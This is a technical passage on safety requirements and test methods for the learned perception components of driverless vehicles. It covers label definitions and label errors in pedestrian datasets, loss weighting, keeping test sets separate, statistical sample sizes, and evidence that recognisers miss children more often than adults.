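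Some end-to-end networks do have intermediate outputs. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a monolithic design, which puts everything in one model, from a modular end-to-end design, which keeps recognisable parts and trains them together. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, uses a form of the second. Its parts exchange learned numerical codes, but the model also produces explicit objects, their attributes and the layout of the road (Waymo, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Engineers can also use such outputs from networks that were not designed for the purpose. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) feeds the internal obstacle detections of an existing end-to-end driving model to a separate safety component.

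Developers can apply SR1, or preferably the table of bands, to an explicit list of objects of this kind, but the driving decision may not depend on the list. If the planner works mainly from the learned codes, the network can list a stop sign correctly while the vehicle drives through it, or the vehicle can stop for a sign that the network never lists. Correct lists would then show that the network can recognise the sign, but not that the vehicle acts on it. Developers would have to add and separately test a requirement that links the list to the planned path, for example that the path ends at the stop line whenever the list contains a stop sign that applies to the vehicle.

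Developers of any design can also place the requirement on the vehicle's behaviour, for example that it stops at the sign on all but one approach in 2,000, regardless of what happens inside the network. Such a requirement is close to the hazard and hard to misread. But the vehicle may stop because it is following a car that stops, or because it has learned that junctions of a certain shape usually have stop signs. It will then pass the test and fail at a junction with a different layout. A recogniser's output shows whether the network found the sign, but with a behavioural requirement alone, testers have to vary the surroundings to find out.

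Kou and colleagues derive requirements for the development process. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands in a control loop instead of broken parts, and apply it to every stage from gathering data to driving. In their motorway example, one unsafe action is training the perception part so that it detects small debris poorly. They trace this to too few examples, poor labels or a network design ill-suited to small objects. They therefore require a dedicated set of images with labelling standards, and a network better suited to small objects. Developers can set requirements like these for a monolithic network too, although the study covers only the modular kind. But the requirements have no pass marks. A developer could build the dedicated data set and still have a vehicle that hits debris, so requirements on the process can support a requirement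 on behaviour but cannot replace it.

Requirements can also go into a separate check on the network's proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer on the vehicle that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break them. Waymo warns that pure end-to-end networks risk failures that nobody can explain, and its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai made a similar point about competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in that argument, though the engineering point does not depend on it. However, the layer can enforce the law at a stop sign only if a map, another sensor or a recogniser indicates that the sign is there. A temporary sign put up that morning will not be on an older map, so the component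 that must find it needs a requirement that specifies a distance, a permitted failure rate and what counts as a stop sign.

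## Carrying the requirement into data, labels and training

A stop-sign requirement can pass expert review and simulation and still have no effect on the recogniser, because the network learns from labelled images, not from the approved document. The training set implicitly restates the requirement, but few people review it, and where it differs from the document the network learns the labellers' interpretation.

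### Four properties of the data

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building the safety case of a learned component while the component is being developed. The stop-sign example with SR1 to SR3 uses this method. Under AMLAS, developers write requirements on the data under four headings (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) and then check the data against them.

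Data are relevant if they resemble what the vehicle's camera will record in its ODD. Paterson and colleagues imagine a vehicle for British roads whose training images come from Germany and from a different camera. They would remove signs that Britain does not use, and they accept the camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is the same. But if the vehicle's camera has a wider lens, a sign 80 metres away might be 10 pixels wide instead of 19, and a network trained on the larger signs could miss it. Sign positions differ too, because most German signs stand on the right of the road and most British ones on the left. Developers could find both differences by photographing a few hundred British signs with the vehicle's own camera and comparing their size and position with the training images. Without this check, the likely result is missing expected behaviour.

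Complete data cover all the conditions in the requirement. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign, though some could never occur. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 for a system with 43 types of sign and three varying conditions. They expect some combinations to have no data, and want developers to find these and justify leaving them empty. Counting the images for each condition separately can miss these gaps, because a set with 500 images in heavy rain and 500 in the dark may have none that combine the two.

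The count also depends on what the tags mean. In *nuScenes* (2020), a public driving dataset from the United States and Singapore, a scene counts as rainy if there are raindrops on the windscreen, whether or not rain is falling. A developer could therefore fill the "rain" row of a table with images taken after the rain had stopped. The recogniser might then miss signs in falling rain, which is another case of missing behaviour.

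Accuracy concerns the labels. Suppose the recogniser must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. Hawkins and colleagues note that because a pedestrian's body takes up space, the labelling rule has to specify which part of it counts, and they suggest the part closest to the roadway. An adult seen from the front is about 50 centimetres wide, so labellers who mark the middle of the body are off by about 25 centimetres, half the tolerance, before the network makes any error. Two people labelling the same images independently would expose a difference like this, unless both had learned the same wrong rule. A consistent labelling mistake is a misunderstood requirement, because the network then does exactly what it was trained to do.

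The evidence also has to match the data requirement. Paterson and colleagues require every bounding box to contain the whole stop sign, including any hidden part. As evidence they cite random checks of the boxes and staff training, but the training they describe covers partly hidden vehicles. This is probably a slip, but an assessor should still ask for records of training on signs.

Balance concerns how many examples the data contains of each thing. Paterson and colleagues ask for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, find too few examples of the signs that warn of particular animals, and merge these signs into one class. This balances the classes, but the recogniser can no longer tell a warning about deer from one about horses. The merge may be harmless, but it changes the requirement, so the requirement's owners should approve it. Classes of equal size can also be imbalanced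 internally, for example if 990 of 1,000 stop signs were photographed by day.

The imbalance is much larger for people. *nuScenes* has 208,240 labelled adults, 2,066 children and 503 wheelchair users, according to the summary sheet *data card nuScenes*. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which covers more than 90,000 people in several driving datasets, also reports that children and wheelchair users are extremely underrepresented. A recogniser trained on such data can have a good average score for pedestrians and still miss most wheelchair users. Counting examples by type of person reveals the shortage only if the labellers recorded the type.

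### Who counts as a pedestrian

Before anyone labels an image, somebody chooses the list of classes and writes a guide for the labellers. These choices determine what the recogniser will report, and they differ between public datasets.

The *nuScenes* dataset labels wheelchair users but leaves them out of its detection task. For that task, its developers reduced the 23 labelled classes to 10 by merging similar classes and dropping those with fewer than 10,000 labels. Children had far fewer labels than that, but the developers merged them with adults into "pedestrian". They did not merge wheelchair users, who became "void", meaning that they belong to no class. Training on those 10 classes does not teach a recogniser to report a person in a wheelchair. If it does report one, the scoring may count a false detection, unless the testers mask out such people.

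*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) labels a wheelchair user as a "rider", like a cyclist, with a separate box for the wheelchair. A vehicle trained on these labels would at least detect the person. But if its software predicts that riders keep to their lane, as Uber's did for bicycles at Tempe, it may not predict that a wheelchair user will cross. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot, which, read literally, excludes wheelchair users.

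Waymo's labelling rules, which *CorrMem* (2026) reproduces, class a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian but leave the bicycle out of the bounding box. The front wheel may be a metre nearer the vehicle's path than the edge of the box, so the planner needs a separate detection for the bicycle or a wider margin. *InfraParis* (2023) also puts people pushing bicycles in its "person" class, while the labelling company Scale AI offers a separate "Pedestrian with Object" class. A developer who combines such sources without reconciling their rules trains the network on conflicting labels for the same kind of scene.

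According to Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, a widely used rule labels anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian. A cyclist waiting at a red light with a foot down is therefore a pedestrian, but becomes a rider on setting off, just when the vehicle most needs a steady prediction. At Tempe, the software discarded an object's history every time its class changed. The rule is also hard to apply when a car hides the feet. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite list of rules can cover every case, and that a longer guide causes other errors because labellers cannot remember it all.

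Labellers need a rule for what box to draw when a parked car partly hides a child. In *CityPersons* (2017), they draw a box for the full body, including the hidden part. If they drew only what is visible, a child 1.1 metres tall might have a box 0.4 metres high. Software that estimated distance from the height of the box, expecting a whole child, would then place a child 15 metres away at about 41 metres. *EuroCity Persons* puts people less than 20 pixels tall, or whose class is in doubt, into "ignore regions", which do not count for or against the recogniser. Waymo's labellers leave out anything they cannot identify as a pedestrian from the image. Unless developers mask those places during training, the network learns that they are background.

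A face on a poster needs the opposite treatment, and again there are three approaches. Waymo's labellers leave posters, statues, mannequins and reflections unlabelled, so training penalises the network for reporting them. *CityPersons* puts them in ignore regions, where training doesn't penalise the network whether it reports them or not. *EuroCity Persons* gives posters and reflections their own class, so developers can train the network to tell them from people. With ignore regions, a life-size advertisement on a bus could make the vehicle brake when no one is there. Penalising the network for reporting posters reduces that risk, but training also needs plenty of images of real people standing in front of posters, or the network may learn to miss those people too.

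None of these rules is wrong in itself. A wheelchair user can safely be labelled a "rider", for example, if the planner treats riders suitably. The danger is a rule chosen for a benchmark and never checked against the hazard analysis. Someone from the safety team should go through the class list and work out what the vehicle will do when it assigns each class.

### How often the labels are wrong

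Labellers make mistakes even with a good guide. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a German street dataset that researchers have used since 2012. Several people searched each image for anyone not yet marked. For each box, 11 people then answered whether it showed a real human, and 11 more answered what the person was doing. The team collected extra answers for boxes on which people disagreed. They calculated the probability that a box contained a pedestrian by multiplying the share of people who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing or walking.

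The original labels had 896 pedestrians. When people under 25 pixels tall and areas KITTI marks as "don't care" were excluded, the new labels showed 228 pedestrians with no box in the original labels and another 156 whose original box overlapped the true one with an IoU below 0.5. This is about one error for every four images. The count depends heavily on the definition of an error. With a stricter probability threshold of 0.8 and a minimum height of 40 pixels, 42 people were still missing entirely, while counting everyone visible raised the number to 683. Some of the researchers worked for Quality Match, a company whose business is checking labels, but the range they report lets readers choose a cautious figure.

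In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, several of the same researchers extended the work to all the main classes (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). They relabelled two street datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then searched 600 random KITTI images and all 500 Cityscapes validation images for objects that the labels had missed. The original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes.

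The KITTI figure overstates the labellers' mistakes because it includes the "don't care" areas that they left unlabelled on purpose. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that most annotators agreed on, missing boxes came to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Misplaced boxes came to 5.5% and 2.1%, and wrong classes to 1.2% and 0.1%. Even after relabelling, the KITTI labels lacked 11.6% of visible objects.

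An unlabelled pedestrian harms both training and testing. In training, the network learns from the image that a person in that place is background, which encourages missed detections. In testing, a recogniser that finds the person is marked as making a false detection. The 2026 study shows how much this can distort a comparison. Against KITTI's original labels, RT-DETR-L, a recogniser trained on them, had an average precision of 78.5%, and Grounding DINO, a general-purpose recogniser, had 29.2%. Against the new labels, RT-DETR-L fell to 27.3% and Grounding DINO rose to 39.4%. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI the order of these two reversed. RT-DETR-L had probably learned which objects KITTI's labellers tended to skip.

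Sometimes nobody knows the right label. Schwirten and colleagues measure this by asking people whether an object is human. Their ambiguity score is 0 if everyone agrees, and 1 if the answers split evenly or nobody can tell. If six people answer yes, two answer no and two can't tell, the score is 0.6. They used a separate model to estimate the answers for the *EuroCity Persons* dataset, removed every training example scoring 0.65 or more, and retrained a pedestrian recogniser. Precision improved, but the recogniser missed slightly more people, especially partly hidden ones.

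That is a bad tradeoff for a child behind a parked car, because half-hidden people are the ones labellers disagree about. Schwirten and colleagues recommend pruning but warn developers to check what they remove. Removing ambiguous people from the test images improved every score for both recognisers, so a safety case should state whether anyone did this.

Relabelling takes time, and in the 2025 study, low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. Asking one simple question per box ("Is it a pedestrian?") introduced several hundred new errors. Software that searches for suspicious labels helps, but it can check only the boxes that a recogniser proposes, and recognisers often miss the same people as the labellers. Of 330 missing or misplaced boxes, one recogniser's proposals missed 21% and another's missed 44%. Under looser conditions, such as no minimum height, the share missed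 rose to as much as 66%.

### Which mistakes the training punishes

The loss function turns the network's errors on the example images into the single number that training reduces. For a recogniser, the loss usually adds up errors in the class, in the position of the box, and in telling objects from background. A common loss for the class is the negative natural logarithm of the score given to the correct class. A score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, a score of 0.40 gives 0.92, and a score near zero gives a very large loss.

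Suppose a training set has 950 speed-limit signs and 50 stop signs, and two networks give the correct class these scores on every sign:

| | Score on speed-limit signs | Score on stop signs | Total loss, equal weights | Total loss, stop signs weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 94.5 | 277.8 |
| Network B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 111.2 | 155.9 |

With equal weights, network A has the lower loss because its small advantage on 950 speed limits outweighs its failure on 50 stop signs. At a threshold of 0.5, however, it would not report a single stop sign. If each stop sign counts five times, network B has a much lower loss, and any weight above about 1.5 is enough to reverse the choice. The choice therefore depends on a number in the training software, even when the safety requirement and the images stay the same.

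Showing the network each stop sign five times has the same effect on the total training loss as giving stop signs a weight of 5 in the loss. Balancing the classes therefore also sets how much each kind of mistake counts. Using equal numbers of every sign gives a missed stop sign the same weight as a missed deer warning, although a hazard analysis would not rate them as equally serious.

Weighting the class still treats all misreadings of a stop sign alike. If network A gives a stop sign 0.40, the loss is the same whether the other 0.60 is on "give way" or "speed limit 50". Developers can distinguish these errors by assigning a weight to each confusion, say 2 for "give way" and 20 for "speed limit 50", and multiplying it by the score on the wrong class. The penalties are then 1.2 and 12. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example, in which mistaking an urgent eye case for one that needs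 only observation is worse than making the same mistake with a semi-urgent case. They leave the balance to the judgement of people who know the setting.

A network trained with heavier weights on missed stop signs will tend to report more red signboards as stop signs, which SR2 limits. Paterson and colleagues suggest training many candidates, plotting missed signs against false ones, and choosing from those that no other candidate beats on both. They also suggest recording the reason for the choice in the development log. The weights should go in the same log, so that an assessor can check whether the developers chose them with the hazards in mind.

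### Synthetic images and automatic labels

Some scenes, such as a child running in front of a fast car, are too dangerous or too rare to photograph. Developers can render such scenes in a simulator or alter real photographs, for example by adding fog. Developers know the exact position of every object, so the labels have no missing boxes. Paterson and colleagues make up for their shortage of heavy-rain images this way.

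Simulated images are only as good as the simulator's model of the world. Software that draws rain streaks over a photograph taken in dry weather may leave out the reflections on the road and the drops on the lens. The recogniser then learns to cope with drawn rain, and if the test images come from the same software, it will pass even if it would fail in real rain. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter. They also warn that if most of the hazardous scenes are simulated, the network may learn the simulator's image defects instead of the hazard. The straightforward check is to test the recogniser on real images of heavy rain that were kept out of training, even if there are only a few.

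Automatic labelling can carry one network's errors into the next network's training data. A trained network proposes the boxes and people correct them, which is much faster than drawing each box by hand. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, drawing a box took an average of 44 seconds. But the proposals leave out objects that the first network tends to miss, and people are better at judging a box in front of them than at noticing a missing one. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), reviewers of pre-drawn boxes on Indian traffic images left about 83% of the annotations unchanged, deleted 6.74% and added 1.28%. The few additions could mean that the first network missed very little, or that the reviewers rarely searched the rest of the image. Relabelling a random sample from scratch would distinguish the two.

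People also tend to accept the class they are offered. In the 2026 study, offering a class raised the share of people choosing it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and 6.1 for Cityscapes. It had no such effect for KITTI, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart than kitchen utensils. Labels are most at risk for objects that look alike, such as a cyclist standing over a bicycle and a pedestrian pushing one.

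Newer systems can work from the written guide. *CorrMem* describes a system in which one AI model outlines the objects, another checks the outlines against the guide, and each correction is stored for use on later images. Its outlines overlapped the correct ones by an average of 83.5% on Waymo images, against 34% for SAM 3, a general-purpose outlining model prompted with only the name of the class. On Cityscapes, where many objects are small and distant, the overlap was 52.5%. Such a system could reduce random errors by applying a long guide more consistently than tired labellers, but it would apply a wrong rule just as consistently, so errors from misunderstood requirements would remain.

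### Keeping the test images apart

AMLAS calls for three separate sets of images. Developers train and adjust the network on development data and compare finished candidates on internal test data. A separate team tests a network on verification data, which the developers must not have seen, only after the developers consider it fit for release. If the developers knew which images the network failed on, they could train it to pass those without fixing the wider weakness.

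The internal test set cannot reliably measure the chosen network's performance because developers use the same set to choose it. Suppose 20 candidate networks each truly succeed on 95% of approaches to a stop sign, and the developers test them on 400 approaches. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 97% by luck. The developers would pick that network and report 97%, a rate it will not reach on the road.

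Data sets are also easy to separate incorrectly when the images come from video. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, successive frames are less than half a metre apart. If developers assign frames to the sets at random, nearly identical pictures of the same sign end up in both training and test data, and the recogniser can pass the test because it has learned that particular sign. All frames from one approach to a sign have to go into the same set, and ideally the verification images come from streets that do not appear in the other sets.

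Verification images serve a different purpose and need not be balanced. Hawkins and colleagues want them to be hard but realistic, and collected by people trying to make the network fail. Paterson and colleagues add images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations of conditions in which human drivers fail, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

A fault in the labelling guide, such as leaving out road workers' paddles, will be in all the data sets, however strictly developers separate them. People who have not seen the guide should therefore label at least some of the verification images directly from the requirement.

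## Measuring whether the required recognition is there

The hard verification images that Paterson and colleagues call for reveal weaknesses, but they do not show how often required behaviour is missing on the road. To measure that, testers also need a sample of normal driving, in which fog, dusk and half-hidden signs appear as often as they do in the ODD. A recogniser that misses 20% of signs in fog and 0.1% elsewhere misses about 10% on a test set that is half fog, but about 0.3% over a year in which 1% of driving is in fog.

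Testers can get such a sample by choosing stretches of recorded driving at random. People then have to list every sign on those stretches, from a survey of the road or by watching the video. If testers build the list from the recogniser's own output, it will leave out the signs the recogniser never reports, and the measured miss rate will be near zero however many signs it misses.

### What counts as a success

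The permitted failure rate applies to each of the vehicle's approaches to a person or object, so the test should count approaches. Most published results instead count people or objects in single images, so they cannot show whether a network misses every child in occasional images or misses some children throughout the approach.

Testers also need a rule for matching the recogniser's boxes to the true ones. The usual rule, an IoU above 0.5, is strict about sideways errors on narrow objects. If a predicted box is the right size but off to one side by a third of its width, it shares two thirds of a width with the true box and the two together cover four thirds, so the IoU is 0.5. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, a sideways error of more than 17 centimetres counts as one missed and one false detection, although the vehicle would probably brake anyway. A rule that limits the error in metres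 would fit a safety requirement better, but testers would then need the true position of every object. They should fix the rule before the test, because a looser rule chosen afterwards can make a weak network pass.

The score threshold matters even more. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight networks on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. For four of the networks, the share of pedestrians missed at each threshold was:

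| Network | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |

The ranking of the first three networks at a threshold of 0 is the reverse of their ranking at 0.75. The figures at 0 also have no use on the road, because a recogniser that reports every candidate would fill the scene with false detections. Testers should therefore use the threshold that the vehicle will use, which the developers should have chosen using images that are not in the test. Comparing two networks at the same threshold can mislead, because a score of 0.5 from one may correspond to 0.3 from the other. A fairer comparison sets each network's threshold so that both produce the same number of false detections.

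### How an average hides distant signs

Suppose a test has 900 near signs and 100 far ones, and the recogniser finds 99% of the near signs and 60% of the far ones. It finds 891 + 60 = 951 of the 1,000, or 95.1%, and passes a requirement of 95%. But it misses 40 of the 100 far signs, which the vehicle most needs to see early. On a test with equal numbers of near and far signs, the same recogniser would score 79.5%. Neither score is enough to determine whether a vehicle at 60 km/h can stop.

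Testers can fix this by reporting each distance band separately, with its own pass mark and the number of approaches tested. The same applies to any group that the hazard analysis treats differently, such as children, wheelchair users or people partly hidden by cars. Testers should choose the groups before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to merge a group with poor results into one with good results.

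Visibility groups need more detail than "hidden" or "not hidden". Khoshkdahan and colleagues grouped pedestrians by which joints were hidden and found that ALFNet's miss rate, at a threshold of 0.5, was about 30 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden and about 4 points higher when an eye was. Someone stepping out from behind a parked car has hidden ankles, so a test that mixes this case with people whose faces are turned away will understate the danger.

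### How many approaches a test needs

If a recogniser misses a share *p* of signs and the approaches are independent, the chance that it misses none in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a test without misses, testers want to know the largest *p* that is still plausible. By convention, they take the *p* that would produce no misses only 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

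To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 approaches without a miss. If a vehicle meets 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, that takes 15,000 miles of driving. After one miss, testers can continue, but they need a longer test. The chance of at most one miss is about (1 + *np*)e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 4.74, so they need about 4,740 approaches. With two misses, they need about 6,300.

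Testers have to fix the number of approaches in advance. If they plan 3,000, see one miss and then extend the test to 4,740, they give the recogniser two chances to pass. A recogniser that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 approaches then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If developers retrain the network after a miss, the count starts again on fresh approaches, because the retrained network is a new one.

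A good recogniser can also fail a short test. One that misses 1 sign in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a miss. To give it an 80% chance of passing, testers need about 19,400 approaches and can allow up to 12 misses. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) makes similar calculations for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and describes the sample sizes in its examples as manageable in practice.

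The same paper combines the failure rate per obstacle with the number of obstacles per kilometre. This step is useful for checking whether a limit is strict enough. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a limit of one miss in 1,000 signs allows one missed sign every 5,000 miles, or more than two a year for a car that drives 12,000 miles annually.

A separate bound of 1 in 1,000 on the miss rate for adults, children and wheelchair users takes about 3,000 approaches without a miss for each group. With ten groups and a 95% bound on each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 40%. Raising the confidence to 99.5% per group lowers this to about 5%, but each group then needs about 5,300 approaches without a miss. Few test fleets will approach wheelchair users 5,300 times in normal driving. Developers will probably have to stage some of these encounters, and the safety case should list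 staged and natural ones separately, since a test track lacks the clutter of a real street.

### Frames from one approach are not separate tests

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but frames from the same approach aren't independent, because a recogniser that misses a faded sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 170 of them during the last 80 metres of an approach at 50 km/h, so a test on 100 approaches has about 17,000 frames but far fewer independent trials.

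Testers can correct for this using the correlation *ρ* between the results of two frames from the same approach, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all frames of an approach succeed or fail together. If each frame's result has variance σ², the sum over *m* frames has variance *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*], compared with *m*σ² for independent frames. Dividing the number of frames by the factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* gives the equivalent number of independent samples. With *m* = 170 and *ρ* = 0.9, the factor is 153.1, so the 17,000 frames are equivalent to about 111 independent samples, slightly more than the 100 approaches.

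If the recogniser missed nothing, the rule of three with 17,000 samples would put the miss rate per frame below about 1 in 5,700. With 111 samples, the bound is 2.7%, or about 1 in 37. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the 17,000 frames equivalent to only about 950 independent ones. Testers can avoid estimating the correlation by counting approaches instead of frames, or by resampling whole approaches when they compute the uncertainty of a frame-level score.

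Published safety arguments don't always allow for this. *The missing link* (2021), a worked safety case for a perception component, uses 1,479 frames of the KITTI street data to estimate how often the component fails to perceive a car ahead. The measured rate is 5.2%, with a 99% upper bound of 6.7%. The standard formula gives this 1.5-point margin for 1,479 independent frames. But KITTI's images come from recorded drives, and if these frames were equivalent to only 150 independent samples, the margin would be about 4.7 points and the bound nearly 10%. The paper has only 67 frames of crowded scenes, so the bound for those is 11%, although the measured rate is slightly lower, at 4.5%.

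Stricter targets require more frames than anyone could label. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that testers would need between about 5 billion and several hundred trillion frames to show that perception is safer than a human driver. The range depends on the assumptions, and it applies only if testers can test two subsystems separately and count on them rarely failing together. Five billion frames is more than five years of continuous video at 30 frames a second. In the paper's measurements on simple classification tasks, the two subsystems failed together too often to meet that condition, which raises the number of frames needed at least tenfold.

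Approaches can be correlated too. A test fleet that drives one route every day may collect 3,000 approaches to only 30 signs. If results at the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, those approaches are equivalent to about 59 independent ones by the same formula. The sample therefore needs many different signs as well as many approaches.

### What the usual pedestrian benchmark measures

Researchers usually compare pedestrian recognisers by their log-average miss rate on *CityPersons*. They set the threshold to allow nine levels of false detections, from one per hundred images to one per image, and take the geometric average of the nine miss rates. The score covers only "reasonable" pedestrians, those at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

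In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) tested whether this score favours the right networks. They trained 44 networks, 11 for each of four designs. Networks of the same design differed only in their random starting weights. They then sorted the networks' errors using the pixel-level outlines of people and objects available for the same images.

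Their categories for missed pedestrians separate people hidden by objects, by other people, or by both from those in clear view. They divide the people in clear view into foreground and background at 22 metres, the distance an emergency braking system needs at 30 km/h. An adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in these images. The test images contain 348 foreground pedestrians and 1,269 in the background. The "reasonable" rule also leaves out some people standing directly in front of the vehicle, whom the new categories include.

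False detections fall into three categories. A scale error is a box centred on a person but of the wrong size, and a localisation error is a box that overlaps a person too little to match. Feifel and colleagues call the rest ghost detections, boxes with no pedestrian near them. They argue that a spare box beside a real person disturbs a vehicle much less than a ghost on an empty road. The table gives the average score of each design in percent, with lower being better:

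| Design | Usual benchmark | Foreground only | Foreground only, with only ghosts as false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The best design stays first, but FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last to second and MDLA-UP-34 falls from second to last. In the final column, FPN-ResNet-50's result is statistically indistinguishable from the best design's. The order for background pedestrians is the same as on the usual benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark mostly measures how well a network finds distant people. A developer who used the benchmark to choose between FPN-ResNet-50 and MDLA-UP-34 would probably have picked MDLA-UP-34, which is worse at finding people close to the car.

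Feifel and colleagues also look for a single threshold at which a network misses as few foreground pedestrians as possible. Of the 44 networks, 37 could find all 348 pedestrians, and the other seven each missed one even at a threshold of 0.01. But even the network with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image at its chosen threshold, which is about 14 a second from a camera at 30 frames a second. The thresholds varied widely between networks of the same design, so a threshold that suits one training run can't simply be reused for the next.

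By the rule of three, finding no misses among 348 foreground pedestrians means only that the miss rate is below about 0.9%, if the people are independent. The researchers also used these images to pick the best version of each network and to set the threshold, so the true rate is probably higher. The network designs date from 2022 or earlier, and the images are single frames.

With the same braking assumptions, a car at 50 km/h needs about 45 metres to stop, so the foreground category leaves out many of the people the car must already have seen. The boundary between foreground and background is a height in pixels, so it also depends on the person's size. A child 1.1 metres tall appears only about 123 pixels tall at 22 metres and would count as background until about 14 metres away. The categories are better than a single benchmark score, but a safety test should define "near" by measured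 distance and the vehicle's actual speed.

### Children and people with darker skin

The best-known answer to whether recognisers miss some groups of pedestrians more often than others has changed since it was first published. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight widely studied networks on 8,311 street images from four test sets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as an adult or a child, and a third settled disagreements. This gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. Only one of the data sets had skin-tone labels, covering 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned pedestrians.

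In the first version, the networks missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults on average. They also missed 38.6% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of lighter-skinned ones, and the paper's title referred to this 7.5-point gap. In the later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the age gap was similar, with 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults missed, but the average gap for skin tone shrank to 0.44 points.

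The original skin-tone gap of 7.5 points, since replaced by the study's own revised results, came almost entirely from two of the eight networks, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each had missed about 39% of darker-skinned pedestrians, against 8% and 11% of lighter-skinned ones respectively. The average gap among the other six was about 0.2 points. In the revised results for dry weather, YOLOX missed 3.5% of darker-skinned and 4.2% of lighter-skinned pedestrians, and RetinaNet also did slightly better on darker-skinned pedestrians. Changes this large on the same images are unlikely to be chance, so a processing error probably affected the first figures.

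Skin tone may still matter. The later figures are averages over networks, and 789 people in one American data set are too few to examine darkness, rain and distance together. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite another study, which found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light. The evidence for a general gap is weak, and it is unsettled whether there is a gap in specific conditions.

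The evidence that networks miss children more often than adults is much stronger. All eight networks did so in the revised study too, and with 591 children the sampling error on their miss rate is only about four percentage points either way. The gap remained in the better networks. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate overall, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children. The gap also remained when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, but this check adds little, since a random sample of adults should have about the same miss rate as all of them.

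Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because children have smaller boxes and the networks tend to miss small boxes. Even if size is the cause, the gap matters for safety. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres appears as tall as an adult of 1.7 metres at 31 metres, but the vehicle has only 20 metres in which to stop for the child. The study also leaves out everyone less than 50 pixels tall, which removes children at distances where it still counts adults. The gap could be larger if children and adults were compared at equal distances. The networks are all research models that work on single images, so the results don't measure how often a commercial vehicle with several sensors fails to detect a child.

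Khoshkdahan and colleagues found differences by posture as well. The networks were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, had straight arms, or were seen from the side. The last group matters most because someone crossing in front of the vehicle is usually side-on to the camera. With nearly 200,000 pedestrians, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so they also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a difference between two rates and does not depend on the number of people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The revised gap between children and adults works out at about 0.43, and the revised skin-tone gap at about 0.01.

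### Weighting errors by danger

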